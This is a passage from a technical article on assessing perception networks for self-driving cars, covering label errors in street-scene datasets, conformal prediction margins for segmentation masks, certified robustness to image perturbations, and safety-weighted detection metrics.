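*The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* reports that when different people labeled the same 30 images, the two versions agreed on 96% of pixels, or 98% after excluding those that either person had marked as unclear. On an image of 1,000 by 500 pixels, the remaining 2% would be 10,000 pixels, more than twice the size of the 4,000-pixel pedestrian in the earlier example. A border tolerance can absorb some of this disagreement, but the percentage does not show how much.

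Agreement can be lower when the classes are hard to define. For *A Dataset for Lane Instance Segmentation in Urban Environments* (2018), two people marked the lanes in 12 driving sequences. Both of them labelled only 67.3% of the pixels that at least one of them labelled.

Labellers also overlook whole objects. In *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them*, Penquitt, Riedlinger and colleagues (2025) checked suggestions from two automatic methods and found 459 errors in the masks for the 500 images of the Cityscapes validation set. They stress that more errors may exist. Only 6.6% of the suggestions from their own method were real errors, so a reviewer has to check about 15 to find one. *Estimating label quality and errors in semantic segmentation data via any model* (2023) shows Cityscapes images in which labellers left areas of road, pavement or car without a class. *Automated Detection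 of Label Errors in Semantic Segmentation Datasets via Deep Learning* (2022) shows both overlooked objects and objects with the wrong class.

Studies of box labels report higher error rates, but these do not apply directly to masks. For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had experts examine the same 500 Cityscapes images and found that 11.1% of the visible objects had no box in the original labels. Even after a careful relabelling, 3.8% were still missing. However, Cityscapes often labels a row of parked bicycles as one group, and the researchers did not count group labels. Every pixel in such a group can have the right class even if the individual bicycles have no boxes. The relabelling raised the number of labelled bicycles by 59% but the number of labelled people by only 4%, so the 11.1% figure probably overstates the problem for pedestrian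 masks.

The rate was 41.5% for KITTI, another collection of street scenes, but this includes areas its creators deliberately left unlabelled. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2025) found that at least 18% of the pedestrian labels in KITTI were missing or inaccurate. The best automatic methods missed up to 66% of these errors.

The pedestrians that labellers overlook are likely to be small or partly hidden, and networks have trouble detecting such pedestrians too. Testing against these labels therefore probably makes the network look better than it is. The premise that all labels are correct is false for the public datasets, so a developer who uses them has to estimate how many relevant objects are missing and include the estimate in the argument.

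### When an evaluation function is sound

The geometric algorithm is unsound with some settings, since it accepted a completely missed pedestrian in the 128-row example. Soundness is achievable for narrower claims, though. Schuster, Seferis and colleagues (2022), in *Unaligned but Safe*, proved that if a predicted box has an IoU of at least α with the true box, enlarging it by a factor of

k = (2 − α) / α

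always covers the true box. The worst case is a prediction that covers only one side of the object. Suppose the true box is 60 pixels wide and the prediction covers its left half, so the IoU is 0.5. The prediction has to grow by 30 pixels on the right, and because it grows equally on both sides, its width increases from 30 to 90 pixels. This is a factor of 3, as the formula predicts.

In practice, most boxes need far less enlargement. For cars in a set of simulated images, the largest ratio Schuster and colleagues measured at this IoU was 2.26 and the average was 1.08. They also showed how the planner's buffer can replace part of the enlargement. A buffer of half a metre lowers the required factor only from 3 to 2.87, because the factor has to work for a large car seen diagonally, which can appear 7.43 metres wide. If the IoU is always at least 0.9, a buffer of 0.82 metres is enough without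 any enlargement.

This factor does not depend on the training images, which avoids the weakest premise in the PVS proof. But the theorem assumes that every object on the road has an IoU of at least α, and only data can support that assumption. An object the detector misses has an IoU of zero, a case Schuster and colleagues leave to later work.

No such formula exists for masks, because a high IoU does not limit how far a missing part can extend beyond the mask. Suppose a pedestrian covers 10,000 pixels, including an outstretched arm 100 pixels long and 5 thick. A mask that misses only the arm has an IoU of 0.95, yet it would have to grow by about 100 pixels to cover the hand. A more useful measure would be the largest distance from any missed pedestrian pixel to the nearest pixel in the mask. Enlarging the mask by that distance in every direction would cover the whole person.

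### What a proof can add

Writing a premise in logic does not make it more likely to be true. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Warwick and the self-driving company Wayve, argues that the operational domain is too large to test exhaustively and that many safety arguments are "inherently statistical". On that view, a theorem about all images is too strong a guarantee, because nobody can establish its premises.

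Two years before the PVS study, Burton had worked on a more modest formulation with Gauerhof and other colleagues. *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning* (2019) requires only that the network meet its safety guarantees with a sufficiently high probability whenever the stated assumptions hold. A test result supports this claim if reaching the target on the sample implies that the probability is high enough. Burton and his colleagues use formulas to show what the developer has to justify, and say that they do not intend them as a complete mathematical model.

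One of their conditions is that the test images can reveal the relevant faults. To examine this, they trained a small network on pedestrian photographs and looked for internal signals that responded mainly to people's legs. One such signal was active in about 85% of cases, but in only 5% when they covered the lower half of each pedestrian. A network that relies on legs could pass a test in which most legs are visible, then miss pedestrians whose legs are hidden behind parked cars.

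Bloomfield and Rushby take a middle position in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), the manifesto for their approach of the same name. They treat a safety argument in ordinary language as an approximation to a valid proof. The developer also records reasons the argument could be wrong, called defeaters, and how each was resolved.

The PVS study fits this middle position. Its proof establishes almost nothing about real roads, but the failed first attempt exposed the premise about labels, which is false for widely used datasets. A careful reviewer might have found the gap without a theorem prover, but the software rejects an incomplete step even when everyone involved finds the step obvious.

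### Putting a number on confidence

Some engineers also calculate how confident one can be in the top goal of a safety case. An assessor rates each piece of evidence, and a formula combines the ratings step by step through the argument up to the top goal. Many of these methods use Dempster–Shafer theory, a generalisation of probability that lets the assessor leave part of their belief undecided. For example, the assessor might assign 70% to "true", 10% to "false" and 20% to neither.

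If an assessor is 100% sure of the two original premises in the pedestrian argument, combining them with Dempster's rule could give 100% confidence in the goal, even though the goal does not follow from them. Cheng, Schuster and Burton conclude that the result is only an upper bound, because the missing premise may be false. If the assessor were 90% sure of each original premise and the doubts were independent, the combined confidence would be 81%. Including the missing premise about labels at 80% would lower it to about 65%. But if the doubts about the original premises had the same cause, both premises could be true together with a probability of up to 90%, so 81% is not a reliable upper bound.

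Some methods let the assessor rate the reasoning as well as the evidence. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) describes one by Hobbs and Lloyd that uses Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked probabilities. The assessor uses its "leakage" setting to state how likely a goal is to be false even if everything beneath it is true. With a leakage of 10%, two certain premises would give 90% confidence in the goal. A Dempster–Shafer method by Idmessaoud and colleagues has a comparable setting. These settings help only if the assessor already suspects a gap in the reasoning.

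Counting defeaters has the same limitation. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a score of 7|10, meaning the developer has resolved seven of ten listed defeaters. If nobody lists the possibility of wrong labels, the argument can score 10|10 without addressing it. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) defines more precisely how numerical confidence passes through an argument, but distinguishes this from work on whether the argument is logically sound, so developers still have to search for missing premises separately.

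Few practitioners seem to trust quantitative methods. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) cites a review by Graydon and Holloway, who found that some methods can produce implausible results and "require further validation" before anyone relies on them for a critical system. It also cites interviews with 19 practitioners, only one of whom expressed a positive opinion of quantitative methods.

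*Certus* (Diemert and Weber, 2025) aims to make the ratings easier to interpret by letting assessors use words instead of numbers. Diemert and Weber's 2026 analysis estimates that assessing an argument with about 350 elements would take 13 hours with Certus, 14 with the Bayesian network and 26 with the Dempster–Shafer method. These figures come from a model, not from timing real assessors. The model allows five minutes for each rating of evidence and 30 seconds for each decision about the reasoning. Most of the gap between 13 and 26 hours comes from the assumption that the Dempster–Shafer method needs two ratings for each piece of evidence.

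The estimates also assume that assessors can rely largely on default settings in four out of five steps of the argument. That saves time, but the step from labels to pedestrians looked complete until PVS rejected it. An assessor would probably have accepted the default there too.

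## Statistical guarantees for segmentation masks

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that finds a margin large enough for a stated share of new images, such as 99%. *Conformal Prediction for Image Segmentation Using Morphological Prediction Sets* (Mossina and Friedrich, 2025) applies it to masks. The paper tests the method only on medical images, but it needs just predicted masks and labels, so a developer could use it with any segmentation network.

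### Measuring the margin

The method handles one class at a time, for example pedestrians against everything else. It enlarges the predicted mask in steps, each of which adds every pixel that touches the mask, so 20 steps add a margin 20 pixels wide. The developer collects labelled calibration images not used in training and counts how many steps it takes in each image for the mask to contain every labelled pedestrian pixel.

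Suppose there are 999 calibration images and the target is 99%. The developer sorts the 999 margins from smallest to largest and takes the 990th. If that is 20 pixels, the vehicle adds 20 pixels around every pedestrian mask from then on. In general, the developer takes the k-th smallest margin, with

k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

where n is the number of calibration images and α is the accepted failure rate. Here, k is 1,000 × 0.99 = 990.

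A new image also needs a certain margin, but nobody knows it during the drive. The guarantee requires the new image to be exchangeable with the calibration images, which means that all orders of the 1,000 images are equally likely. The new image's margin is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the sorted list. It has a 99% chance of being among the first 990, in which case 20 pixels are enough. This reasoning doesn't depend on how the network works or what its errors look like.

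A coverage target of 1 − α needs at least 1/α − 1 calibration images, which is 99 for 99% coverage and 9,999 for 99.99%. The 99% is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have collected. With 999 images, about one set in twenty would produce a margin that covers less than 98.4% of new images. A developer who wants to be 95% sure of covering at least 99% can use the 995th smallest margin instead of the 990th.

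Exchangeability is a much weaker assumption than the one in the PVS proof, but it can still fail. If all 999 images come from sunny afternoons, the guarantee does not extend to rain or darkness. Taking 999 consecutive frames from one drive also does not give 999 separate samples, because neighbouring frames are almost identical.

Like the enlarged boxes, a margin cannot help when the network misses the only pedestrian in an image. The calibration set in the example can include up to nine such images, because their infinite margins take the last nine places in the list. A tenth would make the 990th margin infinite. If the network misses one pedestrian but finds another on the far side of the street, the margin has to stretch from one to the other. Mossina and Friedrich acknowledge that their method can recover distant missed areas only with a large margin.

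The user can relax the requirement by covering only a chosen share of each object. On images of bowel polyps, covering 90% of the polyp's pixels in 90% of images required an average margin of 6 pixels and made the masks 1.25 times as large. Covering 99.9% of the pixels in 95% of images required 69 pixels and made the masks 4.84 times as large.

### Averages that hide a missed child

Conformal risk control is a related method that bounds the average share of missed pixels. Luo and Zhou (2025), in *Conditional Conformal Risk Adaptation*, describe the usual version for masks. It lowers the probability threshold for counting a pixel as part of the object, instead of adding a margin. For each calibration image, the developer calculates the share of true pixels that the mask misses, then adds one imaginary image in which the mask misses every true pixel. The threshold is low enough when the average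 over all these images is at or below the target.

With 999 images and a target of 1%, the shares missed in each image may add up to at most 9. The developer would meet the target if the network missed a little in every image, or if it missed every pedestrian in nine images and nothing in the other 990.

The average can also hide a missed person within a single image. Suppose pedestrians cover 100,000 pixels, of which a distant child covers 900 and a group close to the camera covers the rest. A mask that misses only the child loses 0.9% of the pedestrian pixels, which is within the 1% target. The margin method has the same weakness if the user requires the mask to cover only 99% of the pixels in each image.

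How much protection a figure of 99% offers depends on what the developer counts:

| Unit | Meaning of a 99% guarantee | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel | A randomly chosen pixel has a 99% chance of being right | 5,000 wrong pixels in an image of 500,000, more than the 4,000-pixel pedestrian in the earlier example |
| Share per image | Images lose 1% of their pedestrian pixels on average | The mask misses the distant child in every image |
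| Whole image | The mask covers every pedestrian pixel in 99% of images | The mask misses anyone at all in the other 1% |
| Object | The mask covers 99% of pedestrians | The missed 1% are mostly distant or partly hidden |

For pedestrians, the whole-image version is the strictest of the four because one uncovered person makes the image count as a failure. It also requires the largest margin, because the worst-segmented pedestrian in each image determines its size.

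Lu, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Sets for Instance Segmentation*, tried to give guarantees for individual objects. The user picks a pixel, and their method returns several candidate masks for the object there, at least one of which should overlap well with the true object. For vehicles in Cityscapes, they aimed for a candidate with an IoU above 0.84 in 90% of cases. They achieved this in 84.3% of 121 test cases, and the best single setting of the network achieved it in 66.1%. The guarantee for this version holds only as the calibration set becomes large, and they had 105 calibration cases. They also chose the test pixels at random, which favours large vehicles. A lorry that covers 10,000 pixels is a hundred times as likely to be picked as a car that covers 100. A planner would also not know which candidate is right.

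No choice of unit makes the guarantee hold for each individual image. Luo and Zhou found that the usual method leaves some images with very high miss rates and others with rates near zero. They cite proofs that a guarantee for every possible input is impossible without assumptions about the data. A developer can instead calibrate separately for groups of images, such as day and night, as long as each group has enough images.

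### The price in false positives

Covering more of the true object means labelling more of the background as object. The pedestrian from the earlier examples covers 54 by 194 pixels at 50 metres, and a 20-pixel margin on each side roughly doubles that area. In the street, the margin adds only 19 cm per side, which a planner can easily accommodate. But it also extends 20 rows below the feet, so a vehicle that estimates distance from the foot point would place the pedestrian at 44.5 metres instead of 50. This error is on the safe side, but it makes the vehicle brake earlier than necessary.

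At 10 metres, the same 20 pixels cover less than 4 cm. A single margin in pixels is therefore likely to be too wide for distant people or too narrow for near ones. Separate margins for several distance ranges would fix this, but each range would need its own calibration images.

Lowering the threshold can recover a region that the mask missed entirely, provided that the network gave it at least some probability, but it also adds all the other pixels that pass the lower threshold. In Mossina and Friedrich's comparison on polyp images, covering 99.9% of the polyp pixels in 90% of images made the masks 15 times as large with a lower threshold, but only twice as large with a margin. *Anatomically-aware conformal prediction for medical image segmentation with random walks* (2026) points out that margins enlarge false detections along with real ones.

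The best driving evidence on the false alarms such a guarantee can bring comes from a detector that outputs boxes. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) used conformal risk control to keep the average share of missed objects below 20%. When calibrated on clear days, the detector missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Calibrating on night images brought the figure back below 20% but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. The guarantee held, but the detector was too weak at night for it to be useful, because no planner could drive sensibly with that many false alarms and up to a fifth of real objects still missing.

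The same mathematics can limit false positives by shrinking the mask. In *Controlling False Positives in Image Segmentation via Conformal Prediction* (2025), Mossina and Friedrich aimed to keep false pixels to at most 1% of the originally predicted area in 90% of images. The unmodified polyp masks met this limit in only 16.5% of images. Raising the threshold achieved the goal but kept 53% of the predicted area, and trimming the edges kept 27%.

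A vehicle could use both kinds of mask, steering around the enlarged one and reserving emergency braking for the shrunken one, which is less likely to cause a false alarm. If each mask fails in at most 1% of images, both are right in at least 98%.

### Certifying pixels against small changes

Conformal prediction deals with the errors a network makes on ordinary images. Other research studies whether the mask would stay the same if the image changed slightly. This research began with adversarial attacks, which change an image too subtly for a person to notice but make the network relabel large parts of it. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021) presents a defence with a guarantee.

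Their method makes 100 copies of the image, adds different random noise to each and runs the network on all of them. If a pixel gets the same class often enough, the method certifies that class. Otherwise it abstains, leaving the pixel without a class. The statistical test must show that the network would predict the class more than 75% of the time under such noise. The chance of any wrong certificate among the two million pixels of a Cityscapes image must also be at most 0.1%. A pixel therefore needs the same class in about 97 of the 100 copies.

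A certified pixel keeps its class under every change to the image up to a certain size, called the radius. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all colour values. The radius is

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(τ)

where σ is the strength of the noise, τ is the required share of wins, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75, this gives 0.25 × 0.674 ≈ 0.17.

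Fischer and colleagues tested the method on 100 Cityscapes images at full resolution:

| Network | Pixel accuracy | mIoU | Abstained | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97% | 0.81 | – | 0.5 s |
| Trained on noisy images, no certificate | 91% | 0.57 | – | 0.5 s |
| Certified, radius 0.17 | 88% | 0.59 | 11% | 93 s |
| Certified, radius 0.34 | 34% | 0.06 | 40% | 92 s |

This was the first method to certify a large segmentation network on realistic street images. Most of the lost accuracy came from training on noisy images, and certification lowered accuracy by only another three percentage points at the smaller radius.

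A radius of 0.17 is tiny. If colour values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, an attacker could reach it by changing one colour value of one pixel by 43 of 255 brightness levels. Darkening the entire image by a single level, which nobody would notice, is a change of size 9.8, almost 60 times the radius. The network would probably still segment the darkened image well, but the certificate does not cover a change of that size.

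A certificate also does not guarantee that the class is correct. If the network labels a pedestrian as road in all 100 copies, the method certifies those pixels as road.

### Fewer gaps and faster checks

Fischer and colleagues' method abstains mostly where classes meet, which is also where a planner needs the outline of an object. *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2024) reduces these abstentions by using coarser classes. If a pixel's label switches between car and truck, the method tries to certify the pixel as "vehicle". On Cityscapes, this lowered the abstention rate from 7.3% to 5.2% of pixels overall and from 19.3% to 13.7% at object borders.

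Knowing that something is a vehicle is usually enough to avoid hitting it, so these coarser labels lose little. But road has no coarser class in their hierarchy, so a pixel that switches between road and person, the most dangerous confusion, still gets no label. A cautious planner would have to treat such pixels as obstacles.

Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) apply conformal prediction to the same problem in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*. They define a set of disturbances, such as darkening some of the bright pixels, and apply thousands of random examples from this set to one image. They use the results to calculate a range for every class score at every pixel. A pixel is "robust" if its original class always has the highest score within these ranges, "non-robust" if another class always does, and "unknown" otherwise. Exchangeability is easy to achieve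 here because the researchers draw all the disturbances themselves.

On CamVid, another set of street images, they obtained ranges that cover 99.9% of the disturbances, with 99.7% confidence, in an average of 18.3 minutes. A simpler version on Cityscapes covered 99% at the same confidence in 3.5 minutes. The remaining 0.1% or 1% matters if there is an attacker, who would look for those cases. Randomized smoothing, by contrast, covers every change within its radius.

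All of these methods are too slow to run while driving. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, instead build a network whose scores cannot change by more than a fixed multiple of the change in the image. The gap between a pixel's two highest scores gives its radius, the size of change needed to flip that pixel. An attacker can flip a set of pixels only if the sum of their squared radii is no more than the square of the attack's size. Suppose four pixels have radii of 0.05, 0.10, 0.12 and 0.20, and an attacker can make a change of size 0.17. The squares of the first three radii add up to 0.0269, which is below 0.17² = 0.0289, but adding the fourth brings the sum to 0.0669, so at most three of the four pixels can flip.

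This calculation takes less than 0.1 seconds for a Cityscapes image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, about 600 times faster than randomized smoothing. Limiting it to pedestrian pixels gives an upper bound on the share of them that an attack could erase, which is closer to what a safety case needs than a bound on overall accuracy.

However, few real disturbances resemble small random noise. Fog changes millions of pixels together, and a raindrop on the lens greatly changes a patch of them. Fischer and colleagues note that smoothing can also cover changes that follow a known formula, such as rotations. Anani and colleagues also computed certificates for images taken in bad weather, but these cover only small changes to those images, not the change from clear weather to fog. None of these methods covers objects of a kind that the network has never seen, because they only compare an image with altered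 versions of itself.

In *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026) try to certify robustness to more natural variation. They find the 500 images in a collection that are most similar to the input, measure how these differ, and add noise only along those differences. On photographs of faces, their method reached 84% certified accuracy at a noise setting where ordinary smoothing reached 27%. The same setting produces different amounts of noise in the two methods, so the gap overstates the improvement. Street scenes also vary much more than portraits, and the 500 nearest images might differ in ways that have little to do with weather or lighting.

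### Using a measured margin in a safety case

Conformal prediction is the more useful of the two approaches for the shuttle bus in the earlier safety case, which did not show that the planner's half-metre buffer was large enough to cover errors in the mask. If the 990th margin corresponds to 30 cm at the relevant distance, the developer has evidence that the buffer covers these errors in 99% of images and leaves 20 cm for other errors. This evidence still depends on the labels, because the measured margin can be too small if a pedestrian is missing from them.

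A camera that records ten images per second produces 36,000 in an hour, so the remaining 1% amounts to about 360 images in which the margin would be too small. The guarantee is the same whether these images are scattered or consecutive. An isolated error lasts a tenth of a second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres, and the next image corrects it. If all 360 images are consecutive, the error lasts 36 seconds, in which the car travels 500 metres. Errors probably cluster, since whatever makes a pedestrian hard to recognise in one image, such as dark clothing at dusk, is still there in the next.

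A developer could address this by calibrating on encounters instead of images. The score for each recorded approach to a pedestrian would be the largest margin needed in any frame where the planner still had to act. With 999 encounters, the 990th smallest score would cover 99% of new ones, regardless of how errors cluster within each encounter. But a shuttle that passes 200 pedestrians a day would still need a larger margin about twice a day, and whether anyone got hurt would depend on where those people were standing and how the rest of the vehicle responded.

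## Dataset studies of which perception errors matter

Datasets of recorded or simulated images often include the distance to each object. Researchers can use these distances to rescore a network's errors by the harm each one could cause, without driving a vehicle. Most studies that do this score object detectors, though a few score segmentation masks.

### Missed pedestrians by distance

In *Software architecture for human-centered reliability assessment for neural networks in autonomous driving*, a 2021 paper from the University of Wuppertal, Brüggemann, Chan and colleagues sorted missed pedestrians by whether a braking car could still reach them. Their network, a DeepLabv3+ model with an mIoU of 83.5% on Cityscapes, segmented 50 simulated street images containing 893 pedestrians.

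A segmentation mask does not separate individual people, so the researchers needed a rule for deciding whether the network had found a particular person. Suppose one predicted region exactly covers two equally sized pedestrians standing side by side. The IoU between that region and either pedestrian is only 50%, although every pixel is correct. The researchers' "fair" IoU leaves out the part of the region that correctly covers the other pedestrian, so both pedestrians score 100%.

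They then drew three nested zones ahead of the car. The smallest reaches 12.5 metres, which they give as the emergency braking distance from 50 km/h. The next reaches 25 metres, for normal braking, and the largest reaches 50 metres.

| Area | Pedestrians | Missed completely | Fair IoU of 50% or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 893 | 244 (27%) | 659 (74%) |
| 50 m zone | 305 | 15 (5%) | 125 (41%) |
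| 25 m zone | 95 | 1 (1%) | 12 (13%) |
| 12.5 m zone | 32 | 1 (3%) | 3 (9%) |

Of the 244 pedestrians that the network missed completely, 229 were outside every zone. One was in the nearest zone, too close for a car at 50 km/h to stop in time. That zone contained only 32 pedestrians, so the true miss rate there could plausibly be as high as 16%.

Brüggemann and colleagues describe the zones as placeholders for scientifically established ones. Stopping from 50 km/h in 12.5 metres requires a deceleration of 7.7 m/s² if braking starts immediately, and a delay of 0.3 seconds would add 4.2 metres to the stopping distance. The zones also do not account for how the pedestrians are moving.

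Instead of fixing the zones in advance, a developer can measure how far ahead the network finds everyone. Lyssenko, Gladisch and colleagues (2021), in *From Evaluation to Verification*, define this distance in two steps:

IoU_dist(d) = lowest IoU of any pedestrian up to distance d

dIoU_δ = largest d for which IoU_dist(d) ≥ δ

where δ is the IoU at which a pedestrian counts as found. They tested another DeepLabv3+ network on 486 images from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, with 1,196 pedestrians between 2 and 120 metres away. With δ at 0.15, the network missed nobody within 54 metres. With δ at 0.5, the distance fell to 33 metres. The network's mIoU on these images was only 53.9%, so a poor average did not prevent it from finding everyone nearby.

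A mask with an IoU of 0.5 can still contain a dangerous error. Suppose it covers only the upper half of a 1.8-metre-tall pedestrian 33 metres away. A planner that estimated distance from the foot point, using a camera 1.5 metres above the road, would place the pedestrian at 82.5 metres.

The score also depends entirely on the worst result for any one pedestrian, so a single labelling mistake can change it. Lyssenko and colleagues traced one outlier to a box that contained two people at very different distances. Even if all 1,196 pedestrians had been within 54 metres, finding no misses would only show, with 95% confidence, that the network misses fewer than about 0.25% of such pedestrians. All the images came from one simulated town in daylight.

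Lyssenko and colleagues acknowledge that distance is only a rough measure of danger because it ignores speed and direction. *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving* (2024) incorporates into a detector's training the earliest time at which the car and a pedestrian could collide, given how each might move.

Neither mask study compared several networks, so they do not show whether distance changes which network looks best. The clearest evidence on this comes from box detectors. Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, used the Cityscapes masks to pick out clearly visible pedestrians within about 22 metres, their stopping distance from 30 km/h on a slippery road. They trained four designs eleven times each. The table gives average miss rates over several levels of false alarms:

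| Detector design | Standard test | Near, clearly visible pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| BGC-HRNet-w32 | 9.1% | 1.6% |
| MDLA-UP-34 | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| CSP-ResNet-50 | 11.0% | 2.2% |
| FPN-ResNet-50 | 11.6% | 1.9% |

The same design is best in both columns, but the other three rank in reverse order. The right-hand column counts only false alarms unrelated to any real pedestrian, which also affects the order. Most pedestrians in the standard test are far away, so scores on it depend mainly on detecting distant people.

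When Feifel and colleagues counted detections with a confidence as low as 1%, 37 of the 44 trained detectors found all 348 near pedestrians, and the other seven each missed one. But the 348 exclude people who are largely hidden, such as someone stepping out from behind a van. A developer would have to assess these people separately, since they can be just as close to the car.

### Weighting wrong pixels

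Sorting people into near and far leaves out other things that make an error dangerous. Breitenstein and colleagues combine several of them in a relevance-weighted IoU:

IoU_w = TP / (TP + Σ w(i))

The sum runs over every false positive and false negative pixel i, and w(i) is the pixel's weight. If all weights are 1, the result is the ordinary IoU. Suppose the network detects 3,000 of a pedestrian's 4,000 pixels and adds no false positives, so the ordinary IoU is 75%. If each missing pixel has a weight of 2, the score falls to 3,000/5,000, or 60%. With a weight of 0.5, it rises to 86%.

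Each weight combines five criteria, which increase it when

- many pedestrians or riders are nearby in the image
- the network is unsure of its prediction
- the predicted class is unusual at that position
- the pixel belongs to something close to the car, assuming a speed of 50 km/h
- the confusion could cause severe injuries, with person labelled as road at the top.

On the Cityscapes validation images, the weights raised the score of the one network that Breitenstein and colleagues tested only slightly, from 80.23% to 80.35%. On a small set of difficult images that they chose by hand, the score fell from 74.12% to 72.33%. The largest drop, from 54.1% to 49.0%, was for images that differed in kind from the training data. Only two of the six types of difficult image swapped places in the ranking: those with sensor problems, such as motion blur, and those with physical effects, such as overexposure.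 Because the study tested only one network, it ranks types of image, not models.

They also replaced part of a person with road in one predicted mask. The altered mask had an ordinary mIoU of 60.67% and a weighted mIoU of 56.03%. They present the lower weighted score as a sign that the weights respond to the dangerous error, but they do not give the weighted score before the change, so part of the gap may come from other errors in the image.

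Two of the criteria can work against the purpose of the score. If the network confidently labels a pedestrian in the middle of the road as road, its uncertainty is low and the predicted class is common at that position, so both criteria reduce the penalty for perhaps the most dangerous error a mask can contain. The criteria for distance and injury then have to compensate. The problem matters less when the score is used to find unusual images for further study and training, which is the use Breitenstein and colleagues mainly have in mind.

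### Scores for whole scenes

Some researchers go further and reduce a detector's performance in a scene to a single safety score. Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues first proposed one such score in 2020 and describe it in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025). It starts with conventional measures of detection quality and drops if the detector was slow or missed an object that the car might hit.

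The method predicts how everything will move during the time the car needs to brake, plus 10%. A missed object is critical if, in that time, it would come closer to the car than the safe distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formulas for how much room a careful driver leaves. Only the worst miss in each frame counts, and the method multiplies the score by 0.9 if a collision would have almost no effect, 0.75 if it could cause minor injuries, 0.5 for serious injuries and 0 for a probable death.

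Volk and colleagues illustrate the safety score with a KITTI recording in which they increased the speeds so that a collision would follow. The detector found five of nine objects and raised no false alarms, so its precision was 100%, but it missed a cyclist and the safety score was zero. The example doesn't show how often such a miss happens in traffic.

The safety score changed some rankings. On KITTI, the detector Faster R-CNN had a higher mean average precision (a standard detection score) than YOLOv3, 0.64 against 0.51, but a slightly lower safety score, 0.46 against 0.48. On a simulated motorway, a third detector, RRC, found only 4% of the objects but had the highest safety score of the three, 0.19, because it found more of the relevant ones.

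The same research group in Tübingen later developed *EPSM*, which also covers lane detection. An object in the next lane matters more if the car has misjudged where its own lane ends. EPSM multiplies how critical each object is by how severe a collision with it would be. The worst case in a frame gets a weight of 16, the second worst gets 4, and the rest get 1.

The severity estimate comes from accident statistics, which improves on using four fixed levels. For a 40-year-old pedestrian hit by a car at 50 km/h, the formulas give about a 5% chance of death and an 80% chance of serious injury. The criticality rule is cruder and treats a pedestrian as fully critical within about four seconds' walk of the car, or 5 to 6 metres. That radius depends on the pedestrian's speed but not the car's, even though a car at 50 km/h covers 6 metres in less than half a second.

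EPSM then combines the object and lane scores, giving more weight to the lower one. If object detection scores a perfect 1.0 and lane detection 0.5, the combined score is about 0.56, where a plain average would be 0.75. Finally, EPSM adjusts the result according to whether the detector missed something in the lane the system estimates the car is in.

In one simulated scene, the detector missed a car approaching from the left on a collision course. EPSM's object score fell from 0.74 to 0.04 over 28 frames, while the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stayed between 0.76 and 0.93. Across 4,995 frames from simulated scenes with a collision, the average F1 score for objects was 0.974. The average EPSM score was 0.552 overall and 0.697 for objects alone, which is the fairer comparison with F1. The errors came from a statistical model of a sensor, so these figures do not show how safe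 any real detector is.

### How hard the car would have to brake

*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, a March 2026 study by researchers at Volkswagen's software company CARIAD and the University of Freiburg, expresses errors in terms of braking and steering. These have a physical meaning, unlike a score such as 0.552. For a missed object, its main measure is the hardest braking the car would have needed at any moment during the miss.

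For a stationary object straight ahead, the required deceleration is

a = v² / (2 × (R − v × t))

where v is the car's speed, R the distance to the object and t the delay before the brakes act, which the study sets at 0.3 seconds. At 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, the car covers 4.2 metres in that time. Two distances then give very different results:

| Distance to the object | Left after the delay | Required braking | Zone in the study |
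|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 55.8 m | 1.7 m/s² | Safe (below 2) |
| 20 m | 15.8 m | 6.1 m/s² | Imminent (above 6) |

If the detector first detects the object at 60 metres, the driver behind will hardly notice the braking. At 20 metres, the car needs an emergency stop, and below about 14 metres it would have to decelerate at more than 10 m/s², which the study treats as the limit of the brakes.

The researchers applied the measure to three detectors on nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 recorded driving scenes. They grouped all frames in which a detector missed the same object into one track. Depending on the detector and the type of object, 70% to 84% of these tracks were in the safe zone. The objects were cars and trucks and the detectors output boxes, so the figures do not apply to pedestrians in segmentation masks.

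Each detector also had several hundred "imminent" tracks, but these counts are upper bounds. Before calculating the required braking, the study checks whether the car and the object could meet within five seconds if both accelerated, braked or swerved within set limits. This check ignores lanes and road boundaries, so it does not exclude oncoming cars that will drive past. About 90% of the missed cars that seemed to require hard braking were not in the car's path, and their median sideways distance was more than 20 metres.

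A stricter check that follows only one predicted movement per vehicle reduced the number of critical or imminent misses from 2,946 to 47. This check can fail to count collisions that would follow from a later manoeuvre, so the true number is probably between the two, a range too wide to be of much use for estimating risk.

The safe share can understate the danger of a long miss, because the driver in the recordings could see the objects that the detector missed. One detector overlooked a vehicle in the car's own lane for about 16 seconds, but the required braking peaked at only 2.4 m/s², and both vehicles eventually came to a stop. A car that relied on the detector might have kept its speed, and the braking it needed would have kept rising.

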